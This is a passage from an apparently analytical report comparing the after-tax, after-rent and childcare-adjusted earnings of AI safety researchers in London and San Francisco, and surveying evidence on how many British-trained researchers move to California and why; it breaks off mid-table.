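It isn't clear that Anthropic pays a safety researcher less than a scaling researcher at the same level. If it does, a senior safety researcher in London would have a financial reason to switch to scaling research, which they could do without leaving the city. The £630,000 figure is therefore a poor measure of what safety researchers in London earn or would gain by moving to California.

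City AM also reported that pay for top AI engineers in London was "rapidly converging with Silicon Valley levels". That may be true of the wider market, but Anthropic's salaries for alignment researchers were already equal in London and San Francisco in January 2025.

Pay differs widely between London employers, even outside research. Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic offers £145k for London personal assistant amid AI agent boom*, reported on an administrative job with the same salary as AISI's most senior researchers. City AM understood that some of Anthropic's enterprise sales staff in London could expect almost £200,000 a year. Smaller companies also struggle, although some early-stage start-ups were paying close to £200,000 for the best AI specialists, according to Nicol-Schwarz on the news site Sifted. AISI is therefore competing with much of London's technology industry, including Anthropic's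 research team, which pays the most.

### What happens when the shares become cash

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so staff can in principle sell their earned shares at a public price and no longer depend on arranged sales. Newly listed companies usually stop staff from selling for a while, often about six months. If Anthropic does the same, many employees will first be able to sell freely in about May 2027.

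The run-up to Anthropic's listing showed why private estimates of share values need caution. The company's October filing could have valued it at up to $2 trillion (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic reveals $80bn loss as AI giant files for blockbuster IPO*). Two weeks later, after telling bankers that it planned to raise $69.3 billion, Anthropic withdrew details of the share price because of inaccurate figures (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic retracts $69bn IPO plans after sending inaccurate figures to banks*).

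Shares that an employee hasn't yet earned are a strong reason to stay. Suppose a London researcher joined in September 2025 with a £400,000 grant, earned equally over four years, and the share price has since risen eightfold. (The grant and the rise are invented, though the company's valuation grew by more than that.) The researcher now earns shares worth £800,000 a year. Leaving after one year would forfeit £2.4 million, many times more than the salary difference between any two employers in London. A colleague in San Francisco with the same grant would face the same choice.

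Shares that an employee has already earned, by contrast, make it easier to take a lower-paid job. A researcher who moved from Anthropic's London minimum to the top of AISI's scale would give up £115,000 a year in salary. Ignoring tax and investment returns, £1.15 million from selling shares would cover the difference for ten years. People with that much money can choose a job for its research, its influence or its hours, and some may prefer government or a nonprofit. Anthropic also offers to match some of the shares that employees donate, so a stock market listing could help nonprofits pay researchers better.

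The listing could therefore reduce departures from Anthropic at first and increase them later, as employees' early grants finish vesting. But the company can give its best researchers new grants before the old ones run out, and people who already have enough money may stay because they like the work. Recent recruits joined after most of the rise in the company's value, so they have less stock to sell and may also give up less if they leave.

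OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public that year because of concerns about AI safety. Ingham reported that some critics suspect its finances were also a reason. Until OpenAI lists, its London researchers depend on arranged sales to turn their shares into cash, even if their grants are large. DeepMind's researchers receive shares in Alphabet, which has been public for two decades, so they can sell them once they have earned them. But shares in such an established company are much less likely to multiply in value than shares in a young private one.

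## How much is left after tax, rent and childcare?

A researcher who earns Anthropic's lowest alignment salary and rents alone has about as much left over in London as in San Francisco. Take-home pay is higher in San Francisco because taxes are lower, but higher living costs cancel most or all of the difference. The pay gap between AISI and Anthropic is much larger. It shrinks after tax but remains under any realistic assumption about rent and prices.

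The budgets below use five salaries, all excluding bonuses and shares. Four come from the job adverts: AISI's £110,000 (the middle of level 5) and £145,000 (the top of the scale), and Anthropic's minimums of £260,000 in London and $350,000 in San Francisco. The fifth, $200,000 at a Bay Area nonprofit, is an assumption, so the budget based on it matters less than the salary a nonprofit would have to pay to match AISI.

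### What tax takes

These figures are for a single person with no student loan who isn't saving into a pension.

| Job | Salary | Income tax | Social contributions | Take-home pay | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, level 5 | £110,000 | £33,400 | £4,200 | £72,400 | 66% |
| AISI, top of the scale | £145,000 | £51,500 | £4,900 | £88,600 | 61% |
| Anthropic, London | £260,000 | £103,200 | £7,200 | £149,600 | 58% |
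| Bay Area nonprofit (assumed) | $200,000 | $51,000 | $16,900 | $132,100 | 66% |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | $350,000 | $108,200 | $22,400 | $219,400 | 63% |

Under the rates in the UK government's *Income Tax rates and allowances for current and previous tax years*, income tax on a London salary of £145,000 is 20% of the first £37,700 (£7,540), 40% of the next £87,440 (£34,976) and 45% of the last £19,860 (£8,937). National Insurance, the British social contribution, adds £4,911, based on the rates in *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027* of 8% on pay between £12,570 and £50,270 and 2% on anything above that.

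On the San Francisco salary of $350,000, California's income tax comes to about $28,500 under the state's 2025 brackets, and its 1.3% disability insurance levy adds $4,550. Federal law lets taxpayers deduct up to about $40,000 of state and local tax in 2026, so both amounts can be deducted, leaving a federal taxable income of about $317,000. Federal income tax on that is about $79,700 under the 2026 brackets (IRS, 2025). Social Security and Medicare contributions take another $17,900.

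Anthropic's minimum pay in San Francisco is about 2% higher than in London before tax and 11% (roughly £16,000 a year) higher after tax. Much of the difference comes from where the highest tax rates begin. Britain charges 45% on income above £125,140 (about $166,000), while the top US federal rate of 37% starts at $640,600 for a single person.

Tax also shrinks the gap between employers. Moving from the top of AISI's scale to Anthropic's London minimum raises salary by £115,000 but take-home pay by only £61,000. AISI staff in the civil-service pension take home a little less than the table shows. At level 7, the employee's contribution of about £5,500 reduces take-home pay by only about £3,000 because it also lowers their income tax.

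### Why pay rises above £100,000 are worth so little

British taxpayers can normally earn £12,570 before paying income tax. The government withdraws £1 of this allowance for every £2 of income above £100,000, so it is gone at £125,140. Between those two incomes, an employee keeps £38 of an extra £100 in salary. The employee pays £40 in income tax on the £100, another £20 because £50 of the allowance is lost, and £2 in National Insurance.

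Most of AISI's levels 5 and 6 fall in or just above this band. A promotion from the top of level 5 (£115,000) to the bottom of level 6 (£125,000) raises take-home pay by £3,800 a year. Above £125,140, the combined rate on each extra pound falls from 62% to 47%.

#### Student loans

Many British-trained researchers keep even less, because they are repaying student loans. Those who started a degree in England between 2012 and mid-2023 usually have a "Plan 2" loan and repay 9% of earnings above £29,385. Those with a postgraduate loan repay another 6% of earnings above £21,000. Someone with both loans would keep £2,300 of the £10,000 rise from level 5 to level 6.

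A researcher with only a Plan 2 student loan repays about £10,400 a year at the top of AISI's scale and £20,800 at Anthropic's London minimum. Repayments stop once the loan is paid off, which would take less than three years for a £50,000 debt at the Anthropic salary. Borrowers who move to California still have to make repayments based on their income.

The government is unlikely to make student loan terms much easier soon. It froze the Plan 2 threshold until April 2030, according to AAB's *UK Autumn Budget Summary 2025* (2025). The threshold will stay at £29,385 in 2027–28, according to EconoTimes' *England Raises Plan 5 Student Loan Repayment Threshold to £26,025* (2026). There was almost no room for expensive reform of student loans after the October 2026 Budget, according to Wonkhe's *Everything in the 2026 Budget for higher education and students* (2026).

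#### Childcare

The childcare rules are harsher because a family loses its support all at once. England funds 30 hours of childcare a week, for 38 weeks a year, for the children of working parents from nine months old until school. A family gets none of this if either parent's net income is above £100,000 (Hodges, Shorto and colleagues, 2026, *Childcare Survey 2026*). It also loses Tax-Free Childcare, which covers 20% of costs, up to £2,000 a year per child. Three- and four-year-olds still get 15 hours a week, whatever their parents earn.

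In Inner London, a family with the 30 funded hours pays an average of £185.10 a week for another 20 hours of nursery care for a child under two. At the same hourly rate, a 50-hour place with no funding costs about £463 a week. Over a full year, a family pays about £11,500 with the funded hours and Tax-Free Childcare, or about £24,100 without them. The family loses both if either parent's income goes over £100,000, which raises its childcare bill by about £12,600 a year.

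If AISI promotes a parent from the top of level 4 (£95,000) to the bottom of level 5 (£105,000), take-home pay rises by £4,800 but the nursery bill rises by £12,600, so the family is £7,800 a year worse off. To be as well off as on £100,000, the parent would have to earn about £131,000, as much as many of AISI's team leads. The Centre for the Analysis of Taxation (CenTax), a think tank, estimated that the equivalent figure for the average parent in England would be £124,000 by 2030 (Young, 2026, *Almost 12,000 families could curb pay to keep free childcare by 2030*).

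Parents can avoid the loss by paying more into a pension, because the £100,000 limit applies to income after pension contributions. A parent earning £105,000 at AISI makes a standard contribution of about £4,500 to the civil-service pension, which reduces their counted income to about £100,500. Contributing another £500 or so would preserve £12,600 of childcare support. A parent earning £110,000 would need to contribute about £5,500 beyond the standard amount. The money still belongs to the parent, but they can't spend it until later in life.

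This is much harder at level 7. A researcher on £145,000 would need to contribute about £39,500 more, but the yearly limit on tax-relieved pension saving leaves room for only about £32,000 after counting the civil-service pension. They would need unused allowance from earlier years to cover the rest, and they would have much less cash to live on. It isn't realistic for someone on Anthropic's London minimum.

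Some parents hold their income down. CenTax found an unusual cluster of incomes just below £100,000 in 2022, which suggested that about 1,000 families were doing this, and it expects almost 12,000 to do so by 2030. The employers' group CBI (2026) described staff who cut their hours or refuse promotions to keep their childcare. A parent at AISI might therefore turn down a more senior job for financial reasons, even without an offer from California.

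In the October 2026 Budget, the government confirmed that income tax thresholds would stay frozen until April 2031, according to Professional Adviser's *Budget 26* (2026). BDO's *How will the 2026 Budget affect your plans?* (2026) reports that tax rates on employment income won't change in 2027–28, and its summary of help for households lists no change to the childcare limit. If the limit stays at £100,000, pay rises will push more AISI staff over it. A 5.3% rise would bring someone at the top of level 4 to the limit, before pension contributions are deducted.

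### A single renter

Rent is the least certain part of the budgets. They assume £2,200 a month for a one-bedroom flat in London, including council tax, and $4,000 in San Francisco. Financial News' *UK rent inflation holds at 3.8% as London house prices fall 3.5%* (2026) gives an average rent of £1,411 a month in October 2026, but that figure covers the whole of the UK, so it is little help here. Each extra $500 a month in San Francisco rent costs about £4,500 a year, so readers with better figures can adjust the result.

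Health costs are also assumed. The London budget includes nothing extra for them because taxes fund the National Health Service. The San Francisco budget includes $2,500 a year for the employee's share of insurance premiums and medical bills.

| Job | Take-home pay | Rent | Health | Left over | Converted to pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, £110,000 | £72,400 | £26,400 | – | £46,000 | £46,000 |
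| AISI, £145,000 | £88,600 | £26,400 | – | £62,200 | £62,200 |
| Anthropic, London | £149,600 | £26,400 | – | £123,200 | £123,200 |
| Bay Area nonprofit (assumed) | $132,100 | $48,000 | $2,500 | $81,600 | £61,600 |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | $219,400 | $48,000 | $2,500 | $168,900 | £127,600 |

An Anthropic researcher in San Francisco has £16,000 a year more after tax than one in London, but only about £4,400 more after rent and health costs. That difference would disappear if San Francisco rent were about $4,500 a month instead of $4,000. The gap between AISI and Anthropic researchers in London remains £61,000 because both pay the same rent.

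A single researcher at a Bay Area nonprofit would need a salary of about $201,000 to have as much left over as they would at the top of AISI's pay scale. Someone who leaves AISI for a nonprofit paying less than that will probably have less left over, even if the new salary is higher when converted to pounds.

### A couple with a small child

The family budgets add a partner who earns £50,000 in London, or the equivalent $66,190 in San Francisco, and a child under two in nursery for 50 hours a week. Rent is £3,000 a month in London and $5,500 in San Francisco. The San Francisco family spends an assumed $36,000 a year on childcare and $8,000 on health costs. It might pay somewhat less, because the budget leaves out American tax credits for children and any local childcare subsidy.

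| Researcher's job | Household take-home pay | Rent | Childcare | Health | Left over | Converted to pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, £110,000 | £111,900 | £36,000 | £24,100 | – | £51,800 | £51,800 |
| AISI, £110,000, with £10,000 paid into a pension | £107,900 | £36,000 | £11,500 | – | £60,400 | £60,400 |
| AISI, £145,000 | £128,200 | £36,000 | £24,100 | – | £68,100 | £68,100 |
| Anthropic, London | £189,100 | £36,000 | £24,100 | – | £129,000 | £129,000 |
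| Bay Area nonprofit (assumed) | $185,300 | $66,000 | $36,000 | $8,000 | $75,300 | £56,800 |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | $280,700 | $66,000 | $36,000 | $8,000 | $170,700 | £129,000 |

The two Anthropic families have the same amount left. The exact tie is a coincidence of the assumptions, but having a child makes San Francisco less attractive, mainly because of the larger flat and the family's health costs. Childcare makes little difference to the comparison at this salary, because the London family gets no government support and its £24,100 nursery bill (about $32,000) is not far below the San Francisco bill.

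The second row matters most for AISI families. A researcher on £110,000 who pays £10,000 into a pension, about £4,500 of it the standard contribution, regains the childcare support and has £8,600 more to spend. A colleague on £145,000 earns £35,000 more but has only £7,700 more left over, before making any pension contributions. Moving from level 5 to level 7 therefore brings very little financial gain while a child is in nursery.

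A child also raises the salary a Bay Area nonprofit would have to pay to match the top of AISI's scale, from $201,000 for a single person to about $224,000 for this family.

If the partner doesn't work, neither household has a nursery bill, and the San Francisco researcher has about £13,500 more left after tax, rent and health costs. Britain taxes partners separately, so the London researcher still takes home £149,600. The United States lets married couples file a joint return with wider tax bands, which raises the San Francisco researcher's take-home pay by about $23,000.

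### Adjusting for other prices

To allow for other prices as well, divide the money left over by a price index. The result is called real disposable income:

**Real disposable income = (take-home pay − housing costs) ÷ price index for other goods**

Childcare and health costs should be subtracted along with housing, as long as the index doesn't also include them. The index then covers the remaining costs, such as food, transport and restaurants.

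The price index is 1 for London. If goods that cost £1 in London cost $1.50 in San Francisco, the San Francisco index is 1.5, and dividing a dollar amount by 1.5 gives its value in pounds at London prices. The $1.50 figure is only an illustration.

| Comparison | London, left over | San Francisco, converted at the market rate | San Francisco, at London prices | Index at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
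| Anthropic in both cities, single | £123,200 | £127,600 | £112,600 | 1.37 |
| Anthropic in both cities, family | £129,000 | £129,000 | £113,800 | 1.32 |
| AISI at £145,000 and nonprofit at $200,000, single | £62,200 | £61,600 | £54,400 | 1.31 |
| AISI at £145,000 and nonprofit at $200,000, family | £68,100 | £56,800 | £50,200 | 1.11 |

A single Anthropic researcher has about 4% more money left in San Francisco than in London at the exchange rate, but 9% less after adjusting for prices with the price index. The last column shows the break-even San Francisco price for goods that cost £1 in London. For the single researcher this is $1.37, so if San Francisco prices are higher than that, the researcher is better off in London.

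But the index overstates the difference for people who save a lot. Suppose the single San Francisco researcher spends $60,000 of the $168,900 on living and sends the rest to Britain. The $60,000 buys what £40,000 would buy in London, and the savings are worth about £82,300 at the market rate. That makes £122,300, almost the same as the £123,200 left in London. High prices matter more at a nonprofit, where spending $60,000 would use up most of the money left over.

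Even at London prices, a single researcher who moves from the top of AISI's pay scale to Anthropic's San Francisco minimum has about £50,000 a year more after housing and health costs. Rent in San Francisco would have to exceed $10,000 a month to cancel the gain. Moving to Anthropic's London office would be worth more, at £61,000 a year, so on these prices the gap between the two cities reverses in London's favour.

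### Exchange rates and home ownership

The single Anthropic researcher's £4,400 advantage in San Francisco shrinks to almost nothing at May's exchange rate of $1.3625 to the pound and grows to about £6,000 at the late-November rate of $1.307. The Anthropic family is £3,700 better off in London at the May rate, but £1,600 better off in San Francisco at the November rate.

Owning a home can change the result more than the exchange rate does. Homeowners' housing costs include mortgage interest, upkeep and property taxes, but not loan repayments, which are a form of saving. A single Anthropic researcher who owns a London flat outright has close to £149,600 left, before upkeep and council tax. If the researcher moves to San Francisco and leaves the flat empty, that falls to £127,600.

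Letting the flat would recover much of the loss, but Britain taxes the rent, and a US resident generally has to report it in the US too. BDO reports that British tax rates on property income will rise by four percentage points in April 2027, to 24%, 44% and 49%. The owner could sell instead, but Financial News reported that London house prices had fallen 3.5%. On a £600,000 flat, that is £21,000, more than San Francisco's after-tax lead for a year.

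Unlike British homeowners, people who buy in California can deduct the interest on up to $750,000 of mortgage debt from their federal taxable income. At 6%, interest on a loan of that size is $45,000 a year, and deducting it would cut federal tax by nearly $16,000 for a researcher earning Anthropic's San Francisco minimum. Whether buying makes sense also depends on the price of the home and how long the researcher stays.

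### Oxford and Cambridge

Researchers could also cut their costs by moving from London to Oxford or Cambridge, where tax is the same and childcare is cheaper. In the childcare survey, a full-price 50-hour place for a child under two averages about £21,000 a year in the South East, which includes Oxford, and £20,100 in the East of England, which includes Cambridge. That is £3,100 to £4,000 less than in Inner London.

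Leaving London probably saves more on rent. Average advertised rents outside London reached £1,418 a month in October (Loc, 2026, *UK rental prices reach new highs as supply falls*), although Oxford and Cambridge are expensive by national standards. If a one-bedroom flat in either city cost £1,600 a month, a single researcher would save £7,200 a year compared with the London budget. Regular train travel to a London office could use up much of that, so people who work locally or rarely go in save the most. A researcher who had to take a lower salary to work locally could easily lose more than the move saved. At the top of AISI's scale, a pre-tax pay cut of £14,000 would cancel the saving.

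## How many British-trained safety researchers move to California, and why?

Nobody has published a reliable count of British-trained safety researchers who move to California. ("British-trained" here covers anyone who took a degree or research fellowship in Britain, whatever their nationality.) Training programmes ask their alumni about jobs and publications, but their published results don't include the cities where alumni live. Larger studies track AI researchers across borders, but they don't count safety researchers separately, and the main one gives a figure for Europe rather than Britain.

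### What the training programmes have counted

Many people enter AI safety through a short fellowship or course, so alumni surveys are the obvious source. MATS, a research fellowship, runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. ARENA teaches technical skills to just under 30 people at a time in London. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS.

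| Source | People covered | How they came to be included | What the results cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 72 | 46% of alumni from the first four programmes replied | Type of work, publications, job offers |
| MATS, 2025 | 123 | Alumni chose whether to reply | Type of employer, funding, publications |
| Clay | 647 | Listed a fellowship on LinkedIn | Other fellowships, rough share still in AI safety |
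| ARENA, February 2026 | 29 | Everyone on the course | Career plans on the last day |
| ARENA, June 2026 | 26 | Everyone who finished the course | Career plans on the last day |

Even if MATS had asked its alumni where they lived, the low response rate would have left a wide margin of error. Only 46% responded, so about 85 of roughly 157 people didn't reply. If 20% of those who replied lived in California, the true share could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the others lived there, to 63%, if all of them did. People who have left the field or moved far away may also be less likely to answer.

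The 2024 survey shows that alumni scattered, so training in a programme with a base in Berkeley evidently doesn't commit people to staying there. MATS found that 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. One was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, one had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London, and one said MATS had led to a place in the shared office of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA).

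The 2025 survey can't show how many alumni joined the big AI companies. In the cohort with 18 respondents, MATS put 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs (companies that build the most advanced models). Taken literally, both figures can be right only if nearly everyone on the course joined a company that fits both labels, such as Anthropic. In its summary, MATS reports only that 50% to 80% or more of respondents, depending on the cohort, worked at AI safety nonprofits or companies, and it warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

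ARENA surveys all its participants, but it does so at the end of the course, too early to record any move that follows from their job applications. On the last day of the June course, six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, all secured before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, eight were applying and five planned to apply later. After the winter course, only four of 29 were in a hiring process, and 24 were applying or planning to apply.

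Many of these people weren't living in Britain before their training. ARENA's June participants came from Britain, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina. An American who spends five weeks in London and then takes a job in Berkeley is returning home, so counting that person as a British loss would exaggerate the flow. A useful count would have to record where people lived before and after their training.

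Clay's dataset comes closest to making such a count possible, because LinkedIn profiles usually give a location and a dated list of jobs, but Clay used the profiles for other purposes. About 80% of alumni still seemed to be working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, though this was a quick estimate made without a formal definition of safety work. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies but not on their safety teams.

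Three of the nine fellowships in the dataset, run by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ERA and Pivotal, have taken place mainly in Britain, and together they account for at most 269 of the alumni. If a quarter of those alumni had moved to California, that would be about 67 people over several years. That fraction is hypothetical, and the dataset leaves out alumni who don't list their fellowship, as well as everyone who entered the field through a doctorate or an ordinary job. But these programmes are small, and a plausible guess is that, in total, at most dozens of British-trained researchers move to California each year.

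Programme reports also tend to list impressive destinations without figures for how common they are. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* gives Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI as examples. Google DeepMind and AISI have their headquarters in London, and the Senate is in Washington, but there were 74 fellows that year, so readers can infer almost nothing from three examples about how many went to California.

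### The wider movement of AI researchers

Much better data exist for AI researchers as a whole. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied people with papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of these researchers. Stan (2026) reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submission website, where researchers enter their own details.

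Ma and Yang compare where elite researchers took their first degrees with where they work now. By that measure, Europe kept 60% of its researchers, China 69%, South Korea 77% and the United States 89%. In the sample, the United States gained 2,145 more researchers than it lost. The University of Oxford and ETH Zurich dropped out of the ranking of top institutions, although Europe had become a slightly more attractive place to work since 2022.

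About 40% of Europe's elite researchers work outside Europe, much higher than the American figure. This is an average for Europe, and Britain's share could be higher or lower. Those who left Europe also didn't all go to the United States, let alone California. The 40% reflects all the moves people have made since their first degree, which for some was decades ago, so it isn't a yearly rate of departure.

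The European figure also treats the country of a researcher's first degree as their origin. Someone who graduates in India, takes a doctorate at Oxford and joins a company in San Francisco therefore counts as a loss to India, even though Britain trained them as a researcher. The figure leaves such people out of Britain's losses, and doctoral students from abroad could be a large part of the flow from Britain to California.

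NeurIPS authors are also a poor sample of safety researchers, because many safety researchers publish elsewhere. In MATS's 2024 survey, alumni's most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk; 45% had written one. In the largest cohort in the 2025 survey, 75% of the 20 respondents had published something since the programme but only 30% had a paper at a top conference, so a study of conference authors would miss most of them.

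Data from ordinary professional profiles cover more people but are even less informative about safety researchers. *Talent in, talent out*, by the European think tank interface, used a September 2025 Revelio Labs dataset on 616 million workers and found Germany closing in on Britain for frontier AI talent. That could be because people are leaving Britain, or just as easily because Germany is training or attracting more of them. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes Britain as having only a small share of the world's AI researchers, which is one reason global samples are hard to use for studying British careers.

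#### An older survey of intentions

*The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives some support to the idea that AI researchers everywhere want to move to the United States. Its survey went to 3,030 people with papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed it. Most had taken part in conferences in 2018 and 2019, before the current boom and years before AISI existed or Anthropic hired in London.

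Respondents ticked every country to which they had a greater than 25% chance of moving within three years. The United States was ticked by 58% of those living outside it, followed by Britain, ticked by 35% of those living outside Britain. US residents were also the most settled, as 37% thought they were unlikely to move abroad, compared with 14% to 23% in most of the other countries where respondents commonly lived.

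The 58% who ticked the United States may include people who expected to stay, such as those with a 30% chance of moving, so the figure isn't a forecast that most researchers would leave for America. If everyone who ticked the United States had put their chance at 26%, only about 15% of the whole group would have moved. People could also tick several countries, so the same person might appear in both the American and the British figures. The survey is good evidence that the United States was the most attractive destination and that Britain was fairly attractive too, but it can't show how many people moved.

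### The usual routes

One route to a Bay Area company is a British doctorate, which need not be in machine learning. Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, counted the backgrounds of its technical staff when there were only 24 of them. Twelve had doctorates, nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. A university that tracked only its machine-learning graduates would have missed all twelve. It could also miss people who leave early, like the MATS alumnus who paused a doctorate to join an Anthropic team that builds deliberately misaligned models.

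Another route is a fellowship such as MATS, which places about 120 fellows in each cohort and lets them apply for a further six to 12 months of funded research after the first 12 weeks. For a British graduate who has spent those 12 weeks in Berkeley, taking a job there is a much smaller step than moving from London with no contacts. Contacts seem to matter a lot for getting hired. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor.

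A London placement probably makes a move to California less likely. During the extension that followed one of its programmes, MATS took scholars in London to visit Google DeepMind, where they could pitch their projects to senior safety researchers. They also heard talks at LISA by groups such as Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Scholars at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, went to events there. If people tend to find jobs through those they meet, a fellowship's location could have a lasting effect on where its alumni work. MATS followed up with 18 of the extension scholars about five months later, too few to compare the two cities.

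Established researchers who can get a visa can also transfer within a company, from Google DeepMind in London to its Californian offices or from Anthropic's London office to San Francisco. These moves would be the best evidence of motives, because the employer stays the same. An Anthropic salary buys about as much in London as in San Francisco, so anyone who transfers between those offices is probably moving for something other than salary, such as a promotion, a different project or a partner's job. Companies don't have to publish how many of their staff transfer, and the number can't be worked out from job adverts.

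### Five careers

Individual careers can show how these routes work in practice, although they can't show how common each one is.

| Researcher | Training and work before the move | In California | British-trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | Doctorate in mathematics, University of Leeds | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley | Yes |
| Beth Barnes | Degree at Cambridge, then DeepMind | OpenAI, then founded the group that became METR | Yes |
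| Jan Leike | Doctorate in Australia, short fellowship at Oxford, then DeepMind | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Only through the fellowship |
| Owain Evans | Doctorate at MIT, then research at Oxford | Founded Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley | Only if the Oxford post counts as a fellowship |
| Andy Jones | Lived in London | Anthropic | Not known |

Hilton and Barnes are the clearest cases of British-trained researchers moving to California. Leike and Evans are better described as people who worked in Britain for a while. Both took their doctorates abroad, so Britain lost their experience but hadn't paid for most of their education. Counting everyone who held a short research post at Oxford as "British-trained" would raise the total and include more people who were always likely to leave.

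Three of the five ended up at nonprofits in Berkeley. Hilton and Barnes went to OpenAI first and then left, which suggests they weren't trying to earn as much as possible. But a few years at a company can make nonprofit work affordable, especially for someone with shares to sell, so money may still have played a part in their original move.

Researchers who leave London don't always leave poorly paid jobs. When Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021, he left DeepMind, which was already a well-funded company. The pay difference between those two companies could have been much smaller than the difference between AISI and Anthropic.

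These careers are also a poor guide to the choices people face in 2026. Hilton, Barnes and Leike had all joined OpenAI by 2021. LISA opened in September 2023, and AISI was founded no earlier. A researcher leaving Leeds or Cambridge today has far more safety jobs in London to choose from than those three did. All five people are known because their careers went well, so someone who moved to Berkeley for a fellowship, failed to find a job and came home after six months wouldn't appear on a list like this one.

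### What people say about their reasons

Jones gives the most direct explanation from someone who made the move. In comments on an online forum, Jones wished they had moved to both London and San Francisco sooner, because access to capital and to the places where ambitious people gather mattered far more than the cost of living. Jones admitted that their work as a quantitative trader and machine-learning researcher skewed this view. Jones was also praising London, so the comment is a better argument for living in a major hub than for leaving Britain.

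Family can matter more than any professional reason, and Geoffrey Irving cites it to explain a return to the Bay Area in *Reflections on AISI*. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a post from a debate about whether a community of Bay Area organisations should relocate, also mentions friends and partners. Its writer had worked at four of the organisations and thought that changing jobs so often was possible only because so many were close together. Chance meetings were another benefit, as Oliver Habryka would probably not have revived LessWrong without a friendship formed in the Bay Area. These are reasons to stay in California rather than to move there from London.

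In the 2024 survey, 82% of MATS alumni described their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. One former fellow thought being in Berkeley had made it possible to refine ideas in a way that wouldn't have happened elsewhere. And 30% would have taken part without any stipend, which in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month. This suggests money isn't decisive for a few months at the start of a career, but it is weaker evidence about how a 35-year-old would choose where to raise children.

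People occasionally mention pay. The alumnus who was leaving a doctorate for Anthropic listed savings among the benefits, after the research itself and the experience of working at a leading company. Many people probably see salary the same way, as one of several reasons and rarely the first they mention.

The survey of machine-learning researchers can't show how much pay matters, because pay wasn't a separate answer. Zwetsloot and colleagues asked which of six factors would be important in a decision to move abroad, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. The most common answer was good professional opportunities and environment (91%), followed by lifestyle and culture (79%), political climate (66%) and personal relations (60%). Someone who cared mainly about salary would presumably have chosen professional opportunities, as would someone who cared only about research. The percentages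 also show only how many people shared a concern, not how strongly they felt about it.

Researchers' public explanations for moving may understate the role of pay. People in AI safety often say that they chose the field to prevent a catastrophe, and they may be embarrassed to add that the new job pays three times as much. But a tripled salary doesn't show that pay caused the move, because the researcher might have moved without the raise.

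### Reasons that have to be inferred

A useful test of a rarely discussed motive is whether the researcher had to leave London to satisfy it. If a London employer offers the same benefit, the motive might explain why they left their job but not why they left the country.

Pay can explain why researchers move to California only if they couldn't get a job at Anthropic's London office. That could be a large group, since the company gives San Francisco priority in hiring.

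Access to advanced models and computing power is a plausible reason for leaving a university, where researchers usually have only public models and a limited budget. It is a less convincing reason for leaving AISI, where researchers can already test unreleased models from several companies. Anthropic researchers in London work with the same models as those in San Francisco, although the teams may not have equal access to every project.

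Whether moving to California brings a researcher closer to decision-makers depends on whose decisions they hope to influence. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI work in San Francisco, so someone who wants to change how Anthropic trains its next model has good reason to move. Google DeepMind's leaders are in London, as are the British ministers and officials who rely on AISI's advice, so moving would take a researcher further from the people who make British policy.

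Being near funders is probably a weaker reason to move than it used to be. Meeting a grantmaker in person can help a researcher who wants to start an organisation, and Jones's remark about access to capital may partly refer to this. But Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, which has its main office in San Francisco, also pays for training in London. ARENA thanks it for supporting the programme. A London nonprofit can therefore get Californian money without moving its staff, though its founders may have to travel.

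The social circle is harder to reproduce, but London has part of it. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the cities where most safety researchers work. ARENA's June participants rated the value of working at LISA at 9.4 out of 10, though a few complained that it had become too crowded. The Bay Area's advantage is probably that it has more potential employers within a short train ride, which makes it safer to join a small organisation that might close in a year.

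Time zones may be an underrated reason for moving. London is normally eight hours ahead of San Francisco, so when a Californian team starts work at nine, it is five in the afternoon in London. According to Jones, time zone differences caused most of the friction when Anthropic's staff worked remotely. The company knew it lost some good candidates by asking people to spend at least a quarter of their time in San Francisco, but thought the benefits to its culture were worth the loss. A London researcher whose manager and closest collaborators are all in California may have to choose between working in the evenings, joining a project with a local team, and moving to San Francisco.

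## Who moves to London or comes back?

Some safety researchers have moved from the Bay Area to London, but the named cases are too few to show how many move each year. American companies' growth in London is easier to measure. In early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had about 200 staff there, and their new offices will together have room for more than 1,300 people. Most of those jobs are unlikely to be in safety research, and many will probably go to people who already live in Britain.

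### Moving, hiring and staying

A new London job at an American company can increase the number of safety researchers in Britain, but it doesn't always, and often nobody migrates to fill it. Suppose a company opens a London office and hires 100 safety researchers, all of whom already work in the field. The split of those hires below is invented.

| Who takes the job | People | Effect on the number of safety researchers in Britain |
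|---|---|---|
| Someone from the Bay Area | 10 | 10 more |
| Someone from another country | 20 | 20 more |
| Someone in Britain who would otherwise have emigrated | 15 | 15 kept |
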